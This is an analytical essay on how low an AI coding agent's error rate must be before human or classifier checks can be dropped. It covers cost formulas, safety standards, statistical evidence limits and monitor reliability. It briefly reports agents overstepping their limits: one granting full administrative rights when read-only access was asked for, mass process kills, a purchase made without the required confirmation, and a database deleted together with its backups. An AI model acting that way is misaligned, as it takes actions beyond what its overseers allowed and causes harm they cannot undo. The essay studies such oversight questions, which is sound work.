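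Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in work with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. An automatic process turned those tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the tested code crash with a memory error.

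The proofs came to about 180 million lines, which is too much for a person to review but not for the checker. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

For these programs, the proof can replace both the fuzz tests and a person's search for the same memory errors, within the stated input size. It catches effectively 100 percent of those errors, because it can't be completed while one remains. It doesn't cover anything outside the specification, or what the agent did while writing the code, such as deleting a database.

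People's remaining job is to decide whether the specification is right. This is unusually easy for memory safety, because almost no program should read or write memory outside its own bounds. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows a published standard. In both cases, people had settled what the program should do before Claude began.

The mug shop has no such standard. If its specification required only that a discount code never raise a price, an agent could prove that the original faulty program meets it, and the shop would still sell a $12 mug for $2. A better specification would require a price of exactly 90 percent of the original price, but the owner would still have to decide how to round it, how to handle expired codes, and whether customers can combine codes.

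Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifications have become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. They also warn that a proof may apply only to a model of the program, a simplified version written in the proof checker's language. If the agent leaves part of the real program's behaviour out of the model, the proof can be valid while the program is wrong. Anthropic's proofs reduce this risk because they apply to the compiled code, the version that a processor runs.

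An agent can also draft the specification, but it could misunderstand the requirements, just as it could when writing its own tests. The shop owner could skip the proof and most of the code, but would still need to read the discount rule.

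## How low must the error rate be before checking can stop?

How low the error rate must be depends mostly on what a mistake costs. Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 89 percent of mistakes. If each catch saves $100, checking is worth the money until the error rate falls below about 1.1 percent. If each catch saves $100,000, checking is worth the money until the rate falls below about 1 in 100,000. These thresholds give the lowest average cost, but a company may want a stricter rule for mistakes that could ruin it or harm other people.

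### The break-even error rate

A check pays for itself if it prevents more damage than it costs. Working this out takes the agent's error rate, e, and six other numbers:

- c, the cost of checking one action
- d, the check's detection rate
- L, the loss from a wrong action that gets through
- r, the cost of a wrong action that the check catches, such as the time to redo it
- f, the share of harmless actions that the check wrongly stops
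- k, the cost of each of these false alarms

Without the check, the average action costs e × L. With it, the average cost is:

c + e × d × r + e × (1 − d) × L + (1 − e) × f × k

The terms are the check itself, the mistakes it catches, the mistakes it misses and the false alarms. The check is worth having if this total is lower than e × L, which is true whenever the error rate is above this level:

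break-even error rate = (c + f × k) ÷ (d × (L − r) + f × k)

L − r is what each catch saves. For a $1 check with no false alarms, the formula gives:

| Each catch saves | Detection rate 13.6% | Detection rate 89% | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7.4% | 1.1% | 1% |
| $100,000 | 7.4 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first two detection rates are the ones Anthropic measured for people approving commands and for its classifier.

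A minute of a developer's time costs about $1 at $60 an hour. An automatic check can cost far less, though its false alarms may cost more than the check itself. Suppose a classifier costs 1 cent per action and wrongly stops 0.4 percent of harmless actions, and each false alarm costs $5. The false alarms add 2 cents per action. If catching an error saves $100, the classifier breaks even at an error rate of 0.034 percent, or one error in about 3,000 actions. A cheap automatic check can therefore be worth keeping at error rates far too low to justify a person's check.

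Published models of the same decision make different assumptions about the reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that a person who takes over a decision always gets it right. Under that assumption, the agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost), which is 99 percent when a review costs $1 and an error costs $100. This matches the last column of the table.

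*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead assumes that a fixed share of the work is still wrong after review. If that share is 2 percent and a review costs 1 percent as much as an error, review is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 3 percent. Below 2 percent, review adds more errors than it removes, which could happen if reviewers change things that were already right.

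### Count only the errors that cause the loss

The break-even rate applies only to errors that cause a particular loss. In the benchmark runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 4.3 percent of software-engineering steps were wrong, but only about one step in 1,200 across all the runs was unsafe. Comparing the 4.3 percent with the threshold for a $100,000 loss would make the agent look thousands of times too dangerous, even though most of those errors only wasted time.

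When an agent can make several kinds of mistake, the savings have to be added up:

saving per action = sum over kinds of mistake of (error rate × detection rate × saving per catch)

Suppose one action in 25 contains an ordinary mistake that costs $5, and one in 50,000 destroys $100,000 of data. Ordinary mistakes then cost an average of 20 cents per action, and destroyed data costs an average of $2 per action. Checking every action for $1 each would lose money if the check caught every ordinary mistake but no destructive actions. If it caught 89 percent of the destructive actions and nothing else, it would prevent an average of $1.78 in losses per action, 78 cents more than it costs.

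Often nobody knows what a mistake would cost. The formula can then be used to find the loss above which a check pays for itself. If one action in 1,200 is unsafe, a $1 check that catches 89 percent of unsafe actions pays for itself when each catch saves more than about $1,350 on average. If the check catches only 13.6 percent, each catch has to save more than about $8,800 on average. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends publishing a figure of this kind, the "break-even defect cost", so that readers can compare it with their own stakes.

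### A poor check makes checking look unnecessary

Replacing a good check with a poor one raises the break-even error rate, from 1.1 to 7.4 percent in the table. An agent with a 3 percent error rate is therefore worth checking with the good check but not with the poor one, although the agent is equally dangerous in both cases.

If each error costs $100, that agent causes an average of $3 of damage per action when nobody checks it. The poor check costs $1 and prevents only 41 cents of that damage, so the team is right to drop it. But the team still loses $3 per action, and the good check would have prevented $2.67 of that for the same price. A check's value depends on the share of errors it catches as well as the agent's error rate, so a check that catches nothing isn't worth paying for even if every action is wrong.

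An error rate can be below the break-even threshold because the agent rarely makes mistakes or because the check rarely catches them. A team should therefore calculate the threshold for the best check it could get as well as for the one it has.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Lowering the cost of a mistake also raises the break-even rate, and this does make it safer to stop checking. Suppose deleting the mug shop's orders would cost $100,000, and a backup cuts this to $500. If a $1 check catches 89 percent of mistakes, the break-even rate rises 200-fold, from 0.0011 percent to 0.22 percent.

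Improving the agent by the same factor would be much harder. Gorman (2026) argues in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, as Rabanser and colleagues do, that each tenfold cut in errors is about as hard as the one before. Getting from one unsafe action in 1,200 to 1.1 in 100,000 would take nearly two such cuts. Gorman, who trains software developers, suspects that the cheapest arrangement will still include a person. That seems likely where mistakes stay expensive, although a team can often keep their cost low.

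Backups only help if the agent can't delete them too. In Alexey Grigorev's case, one command removed both the database and its automatic backups.

Tighter permissions instead make serious mistakes impossible or rare. Anthropic reports that an internal agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped it, but an account that couldn't grant that role would have stopped it every time. A sandbox restricts the agent's access to the whole computer in the same way. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

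Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach. If a wrong discount would cost a shop $10,000 a day, releasing it to 1 percent of customers for the first day keeps the loss to about $100, as long as someone notices the mistake before the full release.

Continuing to check may also be affordable. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated companies, argues that a tool pays for itself even with full review if checking its output costs much less than producing it. For example, a person might need two hours to find a one-line fix but only two minutes to read it.

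### How long should a reviewer look?

A reviewer can spend two minutes or twenty on a check, but the formula only accounts for whether a team checks at all. Lijo models a reviewer who needs an average of 5 minutes to find a mistake if there is one. Repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking takes more time than it saves, on average, if the error rate is below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85 percent.

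Above that rate, the best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10 percent of drafts are wrong and 4 minutes when 2 percent are. In both cases, 0.85 percent of finished drafts still contain a mistake. In this model, a better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes that get through until it is good enough to need no checking.

Reviewers also have to know roughly what the error rate is. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs that sometimes contained one planted wrong figure. Under the instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost 600 minutes, so checking broke even at an error rate of 4.5 percent. When the model knew the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing in 96 percent of reviews. It switched from nothing to everything as the error rate rose from 2 to 5 percent, near the break-even rate.

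Lijo then told the model that 3 percent of the drafts were wrong when 30 percent were. The model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. This was one model on one kind of task, but Lijo's calculations also suggest that trusting an agent too much is worse than trusting it too little. Underestimating its error rate tenfold can lead to almost five times the loss of overestimating it tenfold.

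### A million actions a day

A very low error rate can still produce many incidents. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, or 365 million a year, it should expect:

| Error rate | Incidents per year |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | 4.1 million |
| 1 in 1,200 | 304,000 |
| 7.4 in 100,000 | 27,000 |
| 1.1 in 100,000 | 4,100 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.4, or one every 2.7 years |

If each error costs $100,000, the break-even rate is 1.1 errors per 100,000 actions, and at that rate the company would lose $410 million a year. Checking every action would cost $365 million and prevent $365 million of those losses, so under the formula, the company gains nothing by checking. Few companies could afford either the losses or the checking, so an error rate at break-even can still be too high.

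Most actions can't cause such a loss, though. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. If those were the only actions that could cause a $100,000 loss, the company would have 8,000 risky actions a day. At the same error rate, it would expect 33 incidents a year, which would cost $3.3 million. Checking every risky action would cost $2.9 million a year.

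Jarmak also recommends converting the false-alarm rate into a number of stops to estimate the reviewers' workload. At a million actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent means about 4,000 needless stops a day.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Incidents can also happen all at once, which an expected total doesn't show. A thousand copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day if they all misread the same new error message or receive the same faulty update. This rarely happens with a thousand developers, because their habits and knowledge differ.

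Suppose a company has 100 teams, each running an agent with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. If the agents fail independently, the company loses an average of $100,000 a year, and the chance of ten or more losses in one year is below one in ten million. If a shared fault makes them all fail together, the average loss is the same, but the company has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 million at once. With $2 million in reserve, it would almost certainly survive the independent failures but would not survive a $10 million loss.

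Shared faults also weaken checks that rely on other copies of the same model. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine agents voting on an answer. In one of its settings, each agent normally has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, but in one case in ten a shared failure raises that to 80 percent. Without shared failures, a unanimous vote would be wrong about once in 262,000. With them, it is wrong about once in ten. If the model that checks the vote is prone to the same failure, it will approve those wrong answers too.

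Using a different model as the checker should help, but different models can share faults, as they often did in BOBA-Bench. Updating a few agents first also helps, because a fault in the new version then shows up before every team has it.

### The case for lowest expected cost

A company still has to decide what its limit on the error rate is meant to achieve. For small, reversible mistakes, the most natural goal is to minimise expected cost. A company with this goal assigns reviewers where they prevent the most damage, and it doesn't spend $10 to prevent $1 of harm.

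The formula works badly when one loss could end the company. It treats a single $10 million loss like 100,000 losses of $100, although only the first might cause bankruptcy. In principle, L should also include losses to other people, but the person doing the calculation has a reason to leave them out. If the shop leaks its customers' addresses, for example, the owner may pay little while the customers face years of fraud.

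The same conflict exists inside companies. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model a worker who bears only part of the cost of a mistake. Suppose an error costs the company $10,000 but costs the developer only $50 in trouble and rework. With a $1 check that catches 89 percent of errors, the developer's break-even rate is 2.2 percent and the company's is 0.011 percent. At any error rate between the two, a rational developer skips a check the company would want. Huang and colleagues also show that workers can switch abruptly from checking to not checking, so a slightly better agent could lead some of them to stop checking altogether.

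The burden of checking is also uncertain. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the delay that each review causes to other work. If five changes are waiting behind the one under review, an extra minute of reading delays all five.

### The case for matching a competent person

Another standard is that an agent may act unchecked once it makes no more mistakes than a competent person doing the same work. This avoids rejecting a good but imperfect agent in favor of a worse alternative, and it doesn't require putting a price on every kind of loss.

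Human performance is easy to beat in some jobs. When planning for industrial control systems that depend on an operator, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), typically assumes that the operator will fail to act correctly 1 time in 10, or 1 time in 100 at best, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4 percent of dangerous commands, so its classifier does much better than people at that particular check.

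The gap between agents and people is smaller in writing code, but 2025 agents did worse than people, judging by the follow-up fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted. Studies in this field don't give a human rate for agents to match on rare disasters, such as deleting a live database.

The bigger problem is scale. A developer who types 100 commands a day and makes one disastrous mistake per 100,000 commands would cause a disaster about once every four working years. Agents taking a million actions a day at the same error rate would cause ten disasters a day. They would presumably also get far more work done, so it is fairer to compare disasters per finished job. But an agent that takes ten times as many actions per job as a developer needs a tenth of the developer's error rate per action to match the developer on that measure, and even then its mistakes are more likely to happen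 close together.

Companies check the work of competent people too. Most review their developers' code, restrict who can access the live database, and expect people to ask when they are unsure. Matching a developer's error rate therefore justifies treating an agent like a developer, whose code is usually still reviewed.

### The case for fixed limits by severity

Industries that can kill people set a maximum probability for each level of harm. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives these limits for failures of aircraft systems:

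| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | about 1 in a billion |

This approach protects people who have no say in the cost calculation. It also means that making few small mistakes cannot make up for a disaster.

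The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. When British regulators certified Concorde in the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that system design caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the target equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

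None of that calculation applies to a mug shop, and copying the number without its unit would be misleading. For the company with a million actions a day, if each agent takes 100 actions an hour, one disaster per billion actions means one every 2.7 years, while one per billion agent-hours means one every 270 years.

The method for setting an error limit applies to other companies better than the number itself does. Suppose a company's agents take 8,000 irreversible actions a day, there are ten ways they could cause a ruinous loss, and the company can tolerate one such loss per century. Each of the ten can then happen only once in 1,000 years, so the limit for each is about one in 3 billion irreversible actions.

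No single safeguard is likely to be that good, and the FAA doesn't rely on one. It doesn't allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and it counts failures as one if the applicant can't show that they're independent. By that rule, a fault shared by an agent and the model that reviews it would be a single failure. The FAA also warns that meeting the numerical limit isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

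Factories and railways use a related standard, IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems. Its starting point is the risk without protection and the risk that society will tolerate, and the gap between them determines how good the protection must be. An overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2022), lists four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Factor by which the safeguard cuts the risk |
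|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A classifier that catches 89 percent of dangerous commands cuts the risk by a factor of about nine, just short of the lowest level. A person who catches 13.6 percent cuts it by a factor of less than 1.2.

Combining safeguards can reduce the risk much further. Suppose agents attempt 400 disastrous deletions a year and the company can tolerate one loss per decade, so it needs to cut the risk 4,000-fold. The classifier cuts it 9-fold, and a backup that fails to restore only once in 500 times would cut it another 500-fold, for a total of 4,500-fold. But multiplying the factors is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and Grigorev's database and its backups did not fail independently.

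The standard also requires more than these numbers cover. The IEC explains that the levels exist largely because of systematic failures, such as software errors and wrong specifications, which recur whenever the same conditions do. In a study of 34 industrial control-system incidents, 44 percent came mainly from a wrong or incomplete specification. An agent that misunderstands a request fails in much the same way. Applying the full standard would cost a small team more than most of the team's mistakes do, so the case for fixed limits is strongest where an agent can seriously harm outsiders.

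### The case for always asking before irreversible actions

A simpler rule is to require a person's approval before any action that can't be undone. This doesn't require estimating tiny probabilities, and it leaves someone clearly responsible. Anthropic reports a near miss in which one of its own agents tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

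The rule's weakness is that people miss dangerous actions when they have to review too many. If each approval took a minute, 8,000 irreversible actions a day would require 17 full-time reviewers, each seeing about 470 prompts. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 percent of dangerous commands after the first 50 prompts. Limiting each reviewer to 50 prompts a day would require 160 people, and most of the actions they approved would be as harmless as emailing a customer.

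Someone also has to enforce the rule outside the agent. Rabanser and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs. Operator bought some for $31.43 without asking, even though OpenAI had a safeguard requiring confirmation before purchases.

The rule is more practical for a short list of actions, such as erasing live data without a backup or publishing secrets. Claude Code's auto mode blocks some of these with what Anthropic calls hard denies. For example, the classifier never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a person has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. These interruptions are rare enough that people might read what they are approving.

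### Stopping checks for some actions only

A company doesn't have to choose one standard for everything its agents do. It can use expected cost for reversible mistakes and set fixed limits or require approval where one error could be ruinous. For the mug shop, the break-even rates might look like this, with invented costs and no false alarms:

| Action | Cost of check | Detection rate | Each catch saves | Break-even error rate |
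|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a project file | $1 | 89% | $0.50 | Checking never pays |
| Editing a file on a separate branch | $1 | 89% | $20 | 5.6% |
| Merging a change to the checkout page | $30 | 50% | $2,000 | 3.0% |
| Deleting orders, with a tested backup | $1 | 89% | $500 | 0.22% |
| Deleting orders, without a backup | $1 | 89% | $100,000 | 0.0011% |

An agent that makes serious mistakes in 2 percent of its edits and 4 percent of its finished changes could edit files unchecked, but someone should still review what it merges. If the agent might delete files that have no backup, the owner would do better to make one than to wait for the agent to improve.

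Even among similar actions, removing every check may be unwise, because later actions build on earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which the harm from an unreviewed action grows as more of the surrounding actions go unreviewed. In its example, the cheapest policy leaves 78 percent of actions unreviewed when that harm starts at a third of the cost of a review, 8 percent when it starts at 80 percent of that cost, and none when it starts above that cost. Nobody has fitted these numbers to real agents, but they suggest removing checks gradually.

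A team can also check only the doubtful actions within a class. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 actions are wrong, each check costs $1 and catches 89 percent of errors, and each caught error saves $100. Checking every action saves a net $780. If a monitor can pick out 200 doubtful actions with an 8 percent error rate, the other 800 have an error rate of 0.5 percent, which is below the break-even rate of about 1.1 percent. Checking only the doubtful 200 saves a net $1,224. With a weak monitor, the two groups might have error rates of 2.4 and 1.9 percent. Both are above break-even, so the team would have to keep checking everything. Coding agents' own confidence usually separates right from wrong actions more like the weak monitor does.

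The agent itself can decide when to hand over a case, if it has a good estimate of its chance of success. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for this:

hand over if the chance of success is below: reviewer's reliability − (cost of handing over ÷ loss) + (cost of continuing ÷ loss)

An agent should hand a job to a reviewer whenever its own chance of success is below 97 percent, if the reviewer is right 98 percent of the time, handing over costs $20, letting the agent finish costs $10 and a mistake costs $1,000.

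Models don't apply such thresholds consistently by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was for each case. Some models mostly acted once the accuracy exceeded about 53 percent, while others mostly asked a person even above 90 percent. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in two thirds of the comparisons.

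Stating the costs and letting the model reason about them raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about when to ask from 65 to 87 percent. A small model trained on worked examples of the cost calculation got every decision right except one exact tie, but its score fell to about 84 percent when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure. It had learned to apply the threshold, but someone still had to measure the error rate.

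## How much evidence would show that an agent meets the threshold?

To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions wrong, someone has to examine about 3,000 independent actions and find no mistakes. Showing that it gets fewer than 1 in 100,000 wrong takes about 300,000. New models come out every few months, so most teams will switch models long before they could examine that many.

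### The rule of three

If an agent has an error rate of e, its chance of getting n independent actions all right is (1 − e)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record of that length would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

When e is small, (1 − e)^n is close to exp(−e × n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

e ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes n actions without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works well above about 30 actions. For ten actions without a failure, the exact formula gives a limit of 26 percent, so that record is compatible with an agent that fails one time in four.

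| Error rate to rule out | Clean actions needed | Auditor's time, at a minute per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25,000 working years |

Accepting less confidence only slightly reduces the number of attempts needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that ruling out a 5 percent failure rate takes 59 attempts without a failure at 95 percent confidence, and 45 at 90 percent.

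One mistake raises the bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, and two raise it to 6.3 ÷ n. An agent's true error rate therefore has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 actions without a mistake, while one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance.

### The range around a small sample

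Most samples contain some mistakes. For x mistakes in n cases, this formula (Wilson's method, rounded slightly) gives a range that should contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time:

(x + 2 ± 2 × √(x × (n − x) ÷ n + 1)) ÷ (n + 4)

Anthropic's command classifier missed 9 of 52 cases in its first test. This gives (11 ± 5.8) ÷ 56, the range of 9 to 30 percent mentioned earlier. Ten times as many cases with the same miss rate would narrow the range to 14 to 21 percent.

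The classifier's detection rate could be anywhere from 70 to 91 percent, and whether that range matters depends on the decision. For a $1 check that saves $100 per catch, it moves the break-even error rate only from 1.4 to 1.1 percent. But the classifier could miss anywhere from 9 to 30 percent of dangerous commands, a roughly threefold difference.

### Why 1,000 runs can be worth 137

The rule of three assumes independent actions. Runs of the same task aren't independent, because an agent that handles a task well once will probably do so again. The design effect measures how much this reduces the value of a sample:

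design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of runs ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). The SWE-bench results that Bjarnason and colleagues collected for Devstral-2 imply a ρ of about 0.7. Suppose a team runs 100 tasks ten times each and sees no harmful action. If ρ is also 0.7 here, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so the 1,000 runs provide only as much evidence as about 137 independent runs. The upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is then 2.2 percent, rather than the 0.3 percent that 1,000 independent runs would give.

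However many times an agent repeats the same 100 tasks, the results are worth no more than 143 independent runs (100 ÷ 0.7), so new tasks provide much more evidence than repeats. For this reason, Raj and colleagues calculate the margin of error of their consistency scores from the differences between tasks. A team that has recorded no failures can't estimate ρ from its own data, because every run had the same result, so the cautious choice is to count each task once.

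Actions within a run are correlated too. The labelled runs showed that mistakes come in bursts, so 50 actions from 50 different runs provide more evidence about an agent's error rate than 50 from a single run.

### When the grader is wrong

Someone or something has to decide which actions were wrong, and that grader makes mistakes of its own. If it catches a share d of wrong actions and wrongly flags a share f of correct ones, then:

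share flagged = d × e + f × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI graders:

e = (share flagged − f) ÷ (d − f)

An agent that gets 0.1 percent of its actions wrong makes 100 errors in 100,000 actions. A grader that catches 99 percent of errors (d) and wrongly flags 1 percent of correct actions (f) would flag 99 of those errors and 999 of the 99,900 correct actions, or 1.098 percent of all actions. The grader would flag 1 percent even if the agent made no errors.

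The correction gives the right answer, 0.1 percent, only if the team knows f very precisely. An estimate of 0.9 percent for f gives an error rate of 0.2 percent, and an estimate of 1.1 percent gives about zero. To measure f to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 150,000 correct actions by hand.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI grader to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. In a test against human labels, the grader wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs, so whenever it matches fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs, the corrected estimate is zero. The correction also becomes unstable when d and f are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. In BOBA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra rejected wrong and correct code at almost the same rate, so correcting its verdicts would mean dividing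 by almost zero.

For rare errors, it is better to have people re-examine everything the grader flags. In the example, they would look at 1,098 actions and find the 99 real mistakes. This removes the false alarms but does not find the mistakes the grader missed. If a grader with detection rate d finds no mistakes in n actions, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 ÷ (d × n). *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns when used on a company's live transaction agents. With a grader that weak, 3,000 actions without a confirmed mistake rule out only error rates above 0.5 percent, and they do not rule out any error rate if nobody has measured d.

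### Testing for one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft control software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A team testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

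Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't make the method workable, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones take ever longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the test records of six programs and estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. If an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, then:

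chance of running another t hours without failing = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. Someone who wants a 50 percent chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, or have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

None of this was about language models, but the arithmetic is the same with actions in place of hours.

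### Ways around the limit

Some systems can be tested much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their aircraft target needs about 1.3 years of testing. Similarly, if an agent tidies a shop's order database once a night, the owner could test it on years of nightly runs in parallel, using copies of the database. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the limit is then whether people can trust the simulation and the program that grades it. They also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

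Past success is weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has worked n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If all nine of a company's models have worked, the tenth has about a 91 percent chance of working. The remaining 9 percent chance of failure is high for an agent that can delete the only copy of a business's orders.

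A proof can cover a program, but not everything an agent might do. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and careful design are evidence that a program has no faults at all, which is a different claim from saying that it has a low failure rate. The claim of no faults is plausible for the few lines of code that forbid an agent to delete a database, but not for the agent itself.

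Combining safeguards also makes testing easier. If a disaster requires three failures and each happens less than once in 1,000 times, the disaster happens less than once in a billion, and 9,000 clean tests can replace 3 billion. Again, this works only if the failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A team can test for this overlap only by counting joint failures, which are too rare to count. Safeguards that work in different ways, such as a classifier and an offline backup, make independence more plausible but don't prove it.

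Testing a multi-stage accident one stage at a time has a similar weakness. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten test attempts at each stage. They calculate how many attempts, counting each try at a stage as one, the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent. The result is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Coding agents usually keep their progress, because the files they have written and any passwords they have found are still there on the next try.

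### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for an agent that nearly deleted a database and one that never came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used near misses to predict rare failures. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability p that the model would do the unwanted thing, however small. They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), took the ten highest scores, and fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that scored at least that high. Extending the line predicts the highest p in a much larger set of prompts.

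Suppose an agent has at least a 0.01 percent chance of deleting live data in 1 situation in 100, and at least a 0.1 percent chance in 1 in 1,000. Under this method, −log p, where p is the chance of deletion, shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in rarity. With natural logarithms, it falls by a quarter here, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold steps bring it to 3.9, so in 1 situation in 100,000 the agent would have about a 2 percent chance of deleting the data. A test of 1,000 situations would probably have contained no deletions.

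Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method by asking Claude models from 2024 for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72 percent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. They never extrapolated more than a thousandfold, and they drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source.

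That last condition matters a great deal. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method to forecast offensive replies to real users' toxic prompts. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this happens when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. They propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error 14- to 60-fold in two artificial settings. But a company that rents its agent from an AI developer can't retrain it.

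Another method estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find roughly the worst tenth of prompts, search near those for worse ones, and repeat. They then multiply the shares from each step, so three steps of one in ten give a probability of one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they studied runaway and repetitive output, and their probabilities refer to artificial prompts rather than real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results to match the original model's probabilities.

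These methods are good for identifying which situations to worry about. A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten is a poor basis for dropping a check on irreversible actions, unless the predicted error rate is at least a hundred times below the limit.

### What resets the evidence

All of this evidence applies only to one agent in one setting. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-RISK* that a log stops being representative after any undeclared change to a tool, to the software that serves the model, or to the model itself when its name stays the same. A new codebase also requires new evidence. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same program can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other.

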